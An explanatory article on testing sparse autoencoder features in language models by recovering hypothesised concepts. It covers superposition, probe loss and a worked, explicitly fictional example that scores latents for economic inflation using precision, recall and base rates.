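# Recovery of hypothesised features as a test of features extracted from language models

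## Language-model features and why their extraction is hard to judge

Recovery of hypothesised features is a test for methods that break a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts. Researchers name a concept that the model ought to represent, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, then look for an extracted part that tracks it. Finding one counts in favour of the extraction method, and failing to find one counts against it. A team at OpenAI proposed the test in June 2024 as one of several metrics for sparse autoencoders, a popular extraction tool. The test exists because nobody has a list of the features inside a trained language model to check an extraction against.

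### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field still experiment on, an activation from the residual stream has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space called the activation space.

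Interpreting an activation one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (a single unit of a layer) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Knowing that it is active gives little information about what the model has detected in the text.

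Directions have proved more promising than single neurons. In older work on word embeddings, vectors that stand for words, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction in the space stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalised this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as the general version is known, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. "Linear" applies only to the last step, from features to activation. The earlier computation that detects a feature in raw text, such as whether a review is hostile, can still be nonlinear.

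Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models appear to store the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Many cases support the weak version, but success with one concept in one model does not establish that the hypothesis holds for other concepts or models. Even the word-analogy result depends on the test. One well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on the original kind of analogy test but under 30% on a larger benchmark. A model can therefore represent a concept without having a single direction for a recovery test to find.

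### Superposition

Suppose that features are directions. A space with 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Even a slight overlap allows many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

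Overlap has a price, called interference. An example in *Math for AI safety* (2026) has five features in a plane, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon, 72° between neighbours. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto direction 1 gives

$$1 + \cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$$

where the right answer is 1. If only feature 2 is present, the same reading gives 0.31 where the right answer is 0. A threshold can filter out that small false signal. It cannot rescue every combination, though: with features 1 and 3 present, whose directions lie 144° apart, the reading for feature 1 drops to about 0.19, and the threshold would wipe it out too.

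So the arrangement works only while few features are present at once, a condition called sparsity. Elhage and colleagues saw the arrangement appear in small networks trained to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

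These were toy networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, but the case for extracting features with a sparse autoencoder rests on it. If the model packs many sparse features into few dimensions, a method that looks for many sparse directions may be able to recover them. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, deals with a related problem. A long vector compressed into a short one cannot in general be recovered, but it often can be if nearly all of its entries were zero.

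### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network separate from the language model. Researchers run a large body of text through the language model, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few active units. The language model stays fixed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced the recovery metric, describes the two designs that matter most here.

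The encoder first subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers, then multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $n$ rows. Each row works as a template, and the multiplication scores how well the activation fits it. The dictionary size, $n$, is much larger than $d$. For example, some of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small have $n = 32{,}768$ and $d = 768$, or about 43 rows per dimension.

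Next a sparsity rule silences most of the units. In the older design a function called ReLU turns negative scores into zeros:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Nothing in this formula keeps the number of positive scores small, so the pressure towards sparsity has to come from a penalty during training. The TopK design is blunter. It keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

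$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

L0 is the average number of units active on a token. With TopK, the researcher chooses it in advance, whereas with ReLU it depends on the strength of the penalty.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's direction in activation space, so $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active units' directions, each scaled by the unit's value in $z$, plus the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. This form is designed to match the superposition hypothesis.

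Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss. For TopK, the loss is the squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ between the activation and its reconstruction. The ReLU design adds $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute unit values. As a side effect, this term shrinks every active value towards zero, even those that were correct.

The encoder is deliberately weak. Stronger algorithms exist for finding sparse decompositions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover information that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations. The encoder applies one linear map and then a simple nonlinearity, which is close to what a layer of the model can compute.

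### Latents and true features

Researchers often call the units of an SAE "features", which assumes that they correspond to the language model's own features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call them latents because this correspondence has to be established. A latent is whatever unit the SAE's training produced, and the hope is that it will match a true feature, which is a variable that the language model itself represents.

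Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so the number of latents does not show how many features the model has. A dictionary that Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were alive; the rest had stopped firing. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. Even the live latents cannot simply be counted as separate features. The Gemma Scope team, which released an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that many of its latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not prove that 30 million features exist.

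A true feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. They rejected "any function of the input" because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car, and "any property that humans understand" because a model that predicts protein structures may rely on chemistry nobody has described yet. They settled, without much conviction, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they found some evidence for the first view. They trained a second model from a different random starting point and fitted an SAE to it as well. Both SAEs had a latent for Arabic script, and the activity of the two latents correlated at 0.91 across some 40 million tokens.

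### Why good reconstruction is not enough

SAE researchers had no list of true features to check against, so they judged SAEs by the two quantities that training already optimises, reconstruction and sparsity. They considered an SAE better if it reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) states the premise that optimising both quantities together will make the learned directions line up with the true ones.

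Gao and colleagues argued in a footnote that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately at low L0 without explaining anything about them. Suppose a TopK autoencoder has $k = 1$, so that a single latent is active on each token, and the number of latents grows without limit. The latents' directions can then be so dense that every possible activation has one pointing straight at it. The SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly at the lowest possible L0, but it is only a lookup table. An activation that combines French, anger and a question about football gets one latent for that exact combination, and a slightly different activation gets another, so no latent fires on French text in general.

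Gao and colleagues also note that, with the starting weights they use, a TopK autoencoder of infinite width is optimal before training begins.

Real SAEs are finite, but this limiting case shows that adding latents makes low reconstruction error easier to reach whether or not the latents mean anything. For this reason, Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare reconstruction error between SAEs of different sizes. Raising $k$ also makes reconstruction easier, until it becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues later found the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in finite SAEs, using synthetic data whose true features they knew. Most of the SAE designs they tried reconstructed the data well but missed nearly all of the true features.

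Another defect of squared error is that it rewards capturing high-variance directions even when they have little effect on the language model's output. Shi and colleagues report a case from work by Dan Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction at positions after the first token barely changed the language model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations had two latents in the same neighbourhood.

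Combining accuracy and sparsity into a single number did not help either. Bricken and colleagues tried scoring SAEs by the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data together, but found that SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than sparser ones. They relied on a mixture of signals, including reading through latents by hand, and wrote that they had yet to find anything satisfactory. Two years later, in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

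### Four measures, and the question behind probe loss

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell smoothly as they added latents. They proposed four measures to find out whether the latents were also getting better.

- Downstream loss is the damage to the language model's next-token predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.
- Probe loss tests whether the SAE has latents for concepts that the researchers expect the model to represent.
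- Explainability is the degree to which a simple description of a latent covers the cases where it fires and excludes the cases where it does not.
- Ablation sparsity measures how few output tokens change when one switches off a single latent.

Downstream loss is the metric closest to reconstruction, and how good a result looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. On a common scale, where 0% is the loss after setting the activation to zero, the SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2%. But with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Neither figure measures whether any latent means anything. Explainability and ablation sparsity are measured on individual latents, but only on those the SAE has, so an SAE could do well on both while lacking a latent for something important.

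To measure probe loss, researchers start with a concept that a good SAE ought to have a latent for, such as sentiment, and then look for that latent. The paper's abstract calls such concepts "hypothesized features", while the heading of the relevant section calls them "known features". "Hypothesized" is more accurate, because the researchers know only that the concept exists in text. They are guessing that the model represents it as a feature, though the guess is fairly safe for something like the language of a passage.

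A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled concept from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To build one for French, a researcher collects passages labelled French or not French, runs them through the model and records the activations. The classifier learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability that the passage is French. If it does well on passages it has not seen, the activations contain information about whether a passage is French, but this does not prove that the model uses that information. Shi and colleagues point out that probes can predict a wide range of properties even from the activations of networks with random, untrained weights.

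A dense probe can use all 768 numbers in the activation, so its success shows only that the concept is somewhere in them. Gao and colleagues restricted the probe to a single latent. This test is much harder for the SAE to pass, because one latent has to separate French from everything else, and the SAE never saw the labels during its training. The test takes little compute, but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model.

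## Testing one concept: economic inflation as a worked case

To test whether a latent tracks a concept, researchers need texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, and the result depends heavily on which texts they choose. The example below builds a test for economic inflation and applies it to two latents. The texts, latents and counts are fictional. In practice, researchers would search a whole dictionary for the best match, but two latents are enough to show how the scoring works.

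### Defining inflation and collecting texts

In economics, inflation is a sustained rise in the general level of prices, so that the same money buys less. This definition doesn't settle how to label every text. An article about falling prices is about deflation, but a latent for inflation might reasonably fire on it. An article about interest rates may never mention prices, even though economists would read it as being about inflation. Researchers have to decide such cases before they look at any latent, because afterwards it is tempting to decide them in favour of the latent they found. In this example, a text is positive if it discusses a general rise in prices in some economy, past or present. The test excludes texts that are only about deflation or only about interest rates.

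The test has 500 positive examples. Half contain the word "inflation", as in "Inflation reached 9% in June". The other half express the idea without the word, as in "Rent, food and fuel all cost more than last year, and wages have not kept up". The second half is needed to distinguish a latent for the concept from a latent for the word.

There are also 500 negatives, 100 of each of these kinds:

- cosmic inflation, the extremely rapid expansion that many cosmologists think the early universe went through;
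- grade inflation, the tendency of schools to give higher marks for the same standard of work;
- inflating a tyre;
- a rise in the price of one product, such as coffee after a bad harvest;
- other economic news, such as unemployment figures or a company merger.

These texts are hard negatives, which resemble the positives but lack the concept. The texts about the universe, schools and tyres share vocabulary with the positives, while the coffee and merger texts share subject matter with them.

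A careless test set would not distinguish a latent that detects the word "inflation" from one that detects the economic concept. If every positive contained the word and the negatives were recipes and football reports, a latent that fires only on the word would get a perfect score. On the set described above, the same latent would fire on 250 positives, missing the other half, and on 200 negatives if all the texts about cosmic and grade inflation contain the exact word. Only 56% of the texts it fired on would then be about economic inflation.

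Part of this problem is familiar from keyword search. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) notes that a short list of specific terms tends to miss many relevant documents, though most of the documents it finds are relevant. A search for a word as ambiguous as "inflation" may also return irrelevant documents.

Differences other than vocabulary can also let the wrong latent score well. If the positives came from newspapers and the negatives from physics papers and car manuals, a latent for journalistic prose would do well. A latent for percentages might too, since articles about inflation are full of them. The best protection is to draw both classes from the same sources, for instance by taking the texts about cosmic inflation from newspapers too, and to include negatives that contain many numbers.

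### From tokens to texts

An SAE produces a value for every latent at every token, whereas the labels in this test apply to whole texts. Labelling individual tokens instead would show exactly where a latent goes wrong, but many tokens have no obvious label. In models such as GPT-2, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Prices rose across the economy", the activation at "Prices" therefore cannot reflect that the sentence reports a rise. If researchers labelled "Prices" as an inflation token, they would penalise a latent for not responding to words that come later.

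Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem with Arabic script. Their model's tokeniser often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and the latent they studied typically fired only on the second. It therefore missed part of the Arabic text when measured token by token, even though it fired on each character.

Labels for whole texts avoid this difficulty but require pooling, a rule for turning many token values into one score. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares SAE latents with other ways of detecting concepts, takes the mean over all the tokens in a passage. Another option is the maximum. The choice can reverse the order of two texts. Suppose a latent has the value 10 on two tokens of one 50-token text and the value 1 on 25 tokens of another, with zero on the rest of both. The second text has the higher mean (0.5 against 0.4), but the first has the higher maximum (10 against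 1). The mean suits a concept that runs through a whole passage, while the maximum suits one that a writer may mention only once.

A latent "fires on" a text if its maximum value there exceeds a threshold, which the researchers choose on a separate batch of texts to avoid tuning it to the test. Longer texts give a latent more chances to misfire. A latent that misfires on one unrelated token in 1,000, independently each time, would fire on about 5% of unrelated 50-token texts but about 39% of unrelated 500-token texts. If the negatives were longer than the positives, the latent would look worse than it is, so the texts in this example are all of similar length.

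The labels will also contain mistakes. Bricken and colleagues tested a latent for DNA sequences, the long strings of A, T, C and G that stand for nucleotides, and labelled the text automatically with a formula for such strings. The formula missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or gaps. The latent correctly fired on some of these, and each firing counted as an error. When a latent disagrees with the labels, someone has to read the texts before concluding that the latent is wrong.

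### Two latents and the choice of criterion

Latent A fires on 450 of the positives and 150 of the negatives. Latent B fires on 200 positives and only 2 negatives. The usual summaries of such counts are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the texts a latent fires on that really are positive, which is 450 out of 600 for A. Recall is the share of the positives on which it fires, or 450 out of 500. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

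$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is, so a latent with very low recall scores low even if its precision is nearly perfect.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on positives (of 500) | 450 | 200 |
| Fires on negatives (of 500) | 150 | 2 |
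| Precision | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Latent A is clearly the better match by F1, but a breakdown by type of text makes that less convincing. Suppose that 90 of A's 150 false positives are texts about the price of one product and the other 60 are general economic news, with none about tyres or the early universe. Latent A then seems to respond to prices and the economy in general. Suppose also that B's 200 correct firings are all on texts that contain the word "inflation", and that both of its false positives are about grade inflation. Latent B then separates the economic sense of the word from its other senses almost perfectly, but does not respond when the idea is expressed in other words. Other latents may cover those cases, since an SAE can divide one concept among several latents. Neither A nor B matches the definition at the start, and the F1 scores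 alone would not show how each falls short.

F1 also gives precision and recall equal importance, which is a choice. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* gives the general formula, with a weight $\omega$ that sets how much recall matters relative to precision:

$$F_\omega = \frac{(\omega^2 + 1) \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\omega^2 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

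At $\omega = 1$ this score is F1. At $\omega = 0.5$ the two latents score almost the same, with 0.78 for A and 0.76 for B. At $\omega = 0.25$ B scores higher, with 0.91 against 0.76 for A.

How much weight to give precision and recall depends on what the latent is for. A is better for finding every text about inflation, if some irrelevant ones are acceptable, while B is better for treating a firing as evidence that the model is processing inflation at that moment. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on precision because they wanted to show that their latents were not polysemantic.

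Researchers have to fix the criterion before they see the scores, because which latent does better depends on the criterion. If "recovered" means an F1 of at least 0.8, the SAE has recovered inflation through latent A. If it means a precision of at least 0.95, the SAE has recovered inflation through latent B. If it requires both a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.8, the SAE has not recovered inflation. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a study of datasets assembled by automatic detectors, the researchers had decided in advance to make a certain claim only if a measurement reached 0.30. The measurement was 0.068, so they dropped the claim, but they admitted that they had wanted to relax the threshold.

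### When the concept is rare

Half of the texts in the test are about inflation. In ordinary text the proportion is far lower, and precision changes with it. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), which deals with the problem of finding web pages in rare languages, gives the formula. Let $x$ be the share of texts that are positive, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false positive rate, which is the share of negatives on which the detector fires. Then

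$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1 - x)f}$$

Suppose inflation is the subject of 1 text in 1,000, so $x = 0.001$. Latent A has $r = 0.9$ and $f = 150/500 = 0.3$. Out of a million texts, 1,000 are about inflation, and A fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 30% of the other 999,000, which is 299,700 texts, so its precision is about 0.3%. Latent B has $r = 0.4$ and $f = 2/500 = 0.004$. It fires on 400 texts about inflation and 3,996 others, so its precision is about 9%.

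Recall is the same as before because it depends only on the positives. F1 falls to 0.006 for A and 0.15 for B, so B now has the higher F1, although A had the higher F1 on the balanced set and neither latent has changed. Accuracy, the share of texts that a detector classifies correctly, would be even less useful here because a latent that never fired would be 99.9% accurate.

The reason is easier to see with odds. The ratio $r/f$ is how many times more likely a latent is to fire on a positive than on a negative, which is 3 for latent A and 100 for latent B. Multiplying this ratio by the starting odds that a text is positive gives the odds that it is positive once the latent has fired. On the balanced test the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds are 3 to 1 for A and 100 to 1 for B, or precisions of 0.75 and 0.99. When 1 text in 1,000 is positive, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and even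 a factor of 100 raises them only to about 1 to 10.

Psychologists call the habit of ignoring the starting odds the base-rate fallacy, and it can mislead people even about very good detectors. *Language ID in the Wild* describes a language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion. A detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.01% would find nearly all of those pages along with about ten million others, so less than 0.1% of its collection would be in the right language. The paper therefore recommends that researchers always report the false positive rate alongside precision and recall. *AxBench* instead measures how F1 changes as positives become rarer.

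The figures of 0.3% and 9% assume that the other 999 texts in every 1,000 resemble the negatives in the test, which were deliberately difficult. Most ordinary text has nothing to do with coffee prices or unemployment. If latent A fired on 1% of ordinary texts instead of 30%, its precision would be about 8%. Hard negatives help show which concept a latent responds to, but researchers also need a random sample of ordinary text to estimate its precision in ordinary use.

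The sample also has to be large. With only two false positives in 500 negatives, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%. Over that range, latent B's precision falls from about 45% to less than 3% when the concept appears in 1 text in 1,000. For half of its firings to be correct, latent B could misfire on at most 1 negative in 2,500, and 500 negatives are too few to establish a rate that low.

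Rarity can also make the labels unreliable. Finding positives by hand is slow, so researchers may use a classifier to find them in a large body of text. If 1,000 of a million texts are genuine positives and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it will return nearly 10,000 false positives and at most 1,000 genuine ones. A latent could then score well by activating on the same false positives. *Prevalence Determines Precision* adds that methods for learning from noisy labels usually assume random errors, whereas a classifier's errors are systematic. For example, a classifier that looks for the word "inflation" will repeatedly accept texts about cosmic inflation.

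### The Arabic-script latent

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a latent for Arabic script. They used a tiny language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, and an SAE with 4,096 latents. Arabic script avoids most of the difficulties of the inflation example because it has an exact definition. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks, so a short program can label the text without anyone having to judge borderline cases.

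The program gave each string $s$ a score for how strongly it pointed to Arabic script:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, and the right-hand side is easy to compute. Bricken and colleagues set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string came from an Arabic block, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Taking $P(\text{Arabic})$ to be 0.0013, close to the share of Arabic tokens in the data, gives a score of about 6.6 for a purely Arabic string and about −16 for any other, so zero is a natural dividing line. When a token held only part of a character, they sampled places where it occurred and counted how often it belonged to Arabic script. They also scored several stretches of text ending at each token and kept the highest score, so that a non-Arabic character earlier in the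 text did not lower it.

Bricken and colleagues first tested what they called specificity, meaning that Arabic script is usually present when the latent is on. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. This is a measure of precision. In statistics, as *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) sets out, specificity is the share of negatives that a detector correctly does not flag. By that definition, the specificity of latent A above would be 70%.

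Bricken and colleagues measured their latent's 81% precision at the natural base rate, where 0.13% of tokens are Arabic. To reach 81% at that rate, a latent must be more than 3,000 times likelier to fire on an Arabic token than on a non-Arabic one. Latent B's ratio was 100, which gave it 99% on a balanced test set, where 81% would be unremarkable. On a concept as rare as Arabic script, B's precision would be about 11%.

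Precision also depended on how strongly the Arabic latent fired, at 25% when it was barely active and 98% when its value was above 5. Setting a threshold therefore gives higher precision than counting every value above zero as a firing, though it reduces recall somewhat. Bricken and colleagues argued that strong activations matter more, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the output is proportional to its value.

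To measure sensitivity, their word for recall, they computed the correlation between the latent's activity and the program's labels across 40 million tokens. It was 0.74, a figure that reflects both false alarms and misses. They also found a pattern in the individual misses. In a random sample, the latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. A third fired on the first half of characters that the tokeniser had split in two. The SAE had therefore covered much of what the main latent missed, but a score for that latent alone would not include this coverage.

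The inflation test checks only when a latent fires. Bricken and colleagues also examined how their Arabic latent affected the model's output. The tokens it promoted most were Arabic characters and fragments of them. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers changed the output in a way that fitted their interpretation. These results matter because an SAE could pick up a pattern in the text that the language model does not use.

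Finally, they checked whether any single neuron detected Arabic script as the SAE latent did, and found none. They looked at the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20, and it had just one such text, along with 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The latent's direction drew noticeably on at least 27 neurons. Across some 40 million examples, the neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

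The Arabic script case shows that an SAE can isolate a concept very cleanly, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens. Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to analyse, and acknowledged that it would be difficult to write a similar program for most others, such as a latent for text about fantasy games. Economic inflation is much closer to fantasy games than to Arabic script in this respect, because it too would be difficult to identify with a program.

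### Published latents for inflation and rising prices

Some published latents might pass the inflation test. The closest candidate comes from Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, and is part of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for that model family. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of many public SAEs, lists it under the label "inflation and its effects". It fires on 0.080% of tokens, and the output tokens it promotes most include "inflation", "deflation" and the Spanish "inflación".

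This is suggestive, but a language model wrote the label, and promoted tokens only indicate what the model under study may write next, not which texts activate the latent. A latent that fires on "the central bank is worried about" could promote the word "inflation" without being active in a long passage about the cost of living. Only a test on labelled texts can settle this, and they should include texts about cosmic inflation and tyre inflation.

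Other entries show how much a latent's label can differ from the tokens it promotes. A latent from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B promotes "inflation" above every other token, but its Neuronpedia label is "references to economic crises and recovery measures". Its next tokens, which include "GDP" and "unemployment", suggest that the broader label may well be right. Another latent from the same model has a label that mentions inflation and housing markets, while its top tokens on Neuronpedia include "demand", "prices" and "scarcity". A latent from the larger Gemma 3 27B is labelled "inflation and economic concerns". It promotes "inflation" and "inflación", but its other top tokens include "startGame" and "clickView", which look like fragments of computer code.

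Sometimes a single latent has two labels that predict different behaviour. For one latent in GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia shows a description from GPT-3.5 Turbo about financial and economic contexts with a focus on prices, and another from GPT-4o mini that reads "mentions of 'price'". The latent should fire on "Groceries cost more than they did last year" according to the first label, but not according to the second.

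Even good scores for automatic labels prove little. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well in an automated check because the check depended mostly on recall and hardly penalised an explanation for being too broad. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 write explanations of latents and then predict from them where each latent would fire. Latents from a model with random weights got a higher median score than those from the trained model. Many of the random model's latents fired on one particular token, which made them easy to describe.

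How often a latent fires limits how well it could detect inflation. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 0.1% of tokens are about inflation. The Llama latent for economic crises fires on 0.497% of tokens, so at most about a fifth of its firings could be on inflation. The latent from Gemma 3 27B fires on 0.007% of tokens and could cover at most 7% of the inflation tokens, though it might still fire once in many of the texts. The latent from Gemma 3 12B fires on 0.080% and could have both high precision and high recall. Another candidate, from the earlier Gemma 2 2B, promotes "inflation" and "prices", and its label mentions inflation and economic statistics. According to Neuronpedia, it fires on 0.295% of tokens, which would limit its precision to about a third.

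Published latents can also reveal negative examples that the test lacks. One latent in GPT-2 small has labels about rising and falling prices, and Neuronpedia lists "prices", "incomes" and "wages" among the tokens it promotes, but also "temperatures". It may track quantities that go up and down in general. None of the negatives in the inflation test would reveal this, so the test also needs negatives about changes in quantities unrelated to prices, such as a report that temperatures rose across the country.

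People can search for candidates among more than 50 million latents and other vectors on Neuronpedia, either by the wording of the labels or by running their own text through a model. Running text is safer, because a search for "inflation" in the labels could easily miss the Llama latent that promotes the word most strongly.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* lists price increases among the features that OpenAI found in GPT-4. Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* reports that OpenAI showed fragments of documents in which the price-increase feature was active. Price increases are a broader concept than inflation, since the price of coffee can rise while prices in general stay flat. If the description is accurate, the feature should fire on many of the one-product negatives, as latent A did. However, OpenAI's *Extracting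 concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) warns that many of the features also fired on text unrelated to their apparent concept, and that the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

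## Scoring every extracted feature with probes

The inflation test compared two latents on one concept. To get a single number for a whole SAE, Gao and colleagues tested every latent on each of 61 labelled concepts. They fitted a small probe to each latent's value, instead of setting a threshold for firing, and measured how well the probe predicted the label.

### The algorithm

Each concept comes as a binary classification dataset, which is a collection of examples labelled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For each dataset, Gao and colleagues did the following:

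1. Take one latent and fit a probe that predicts the label from that latent's value alone.
2. Do the same for every other latent in the SAE.
3. Keep the lowest loss that any latent achieved.

The SAE's score, its probe loss, is the average of the 61 lowest losses.

The probe has two adjustable numbers, a weight $w$ and an offset $b$. If latent $i$ has the value $z_i$ on an example, the probe gives the concept a probability of $\sigma(wz_i + b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss on that example is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs 0.105, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.303. For one dataset, the whole procedure is

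$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the label and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The June 2024 preprint by Gao and colleagues omits the minus sign. Taken literally, its equation would select the probe that was most confidently wrong. The version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 has the sign.

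Gao and colleagues used the Newton-Raphson method to find the best $w$ and $b$. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of these two numbers, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. At each step, the method approximates the bowl by a quadratic surface and jumps to that surface's lowest point. With only two numbers to adjust, each step takes little arithmetic, which matters when fitting about 2 million probes for an SAE with 32,768 latents, or about a billion for the one with 16 million.

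The weight can be negative, so a latent whose value drops when the concept appears can score as well as one whose value rises. If a dataset contained only French and English passages, a latent for English would pass as a latent for French. It would score much worse if the non-French passages came from many languages.

The equation uses one value $z_i$ per example but does not specify how to compute it from the example's many tokens. It also takes the minimum over a very large number of latents, some of which will do well by chance, and the paper does not mention checking the best latent on separate examples.

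### What a loss of 0.49 means

A probe that ignores its latent and always answers 0.5 has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, on a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives. This is the chance level. If a share $p$ of the examples are positive, the best constant answer is $p$, and the chance level becomes

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The best constant guess has a loss of 0.562 when a quarter of the examples are positive and 0.325 when a tenth are. A loss of 0.5 is therefore better than the best constant guess on a balanced dataset, but worse on one with 10% positives.

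The two inflation latents show what kind of latent scores well on this metric. Latent A fires on 450 of the 500 positives and 150 of the 500 negatives, while latent B fires on 200 positives and 2 negatives. If we simplify a latent's value to 1 when it fires on a text and 0 when it does not, the best probe only has to learn the share of positives among the texts where the latent fires and the share among the rest.

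| | A fires | A silent | B fires | B silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 600 | 400 | 202 | 798 |
| Share about inflation | 75% | 12.5% | 99% | 38% |
| Average loss per text | 0.562 | 0.377 | 0.056 | 0.662 |

Weighting each loss by its number of texts gives 0.49 for A and 0.54 for B. A has the lower loss, so the SAE's result for inflation is 0.49, even though A seems to respond to prices and the economy in general. B doesn't fire on 798 texts, and the probe's predictions on those can be little better than chance. If B fired on all 250 positives that contain the word "inflation", rather than on 200 of them, its loss would also be 0.49, even though it would still miss half of the concept, while A covers nearly all of it along with much else.

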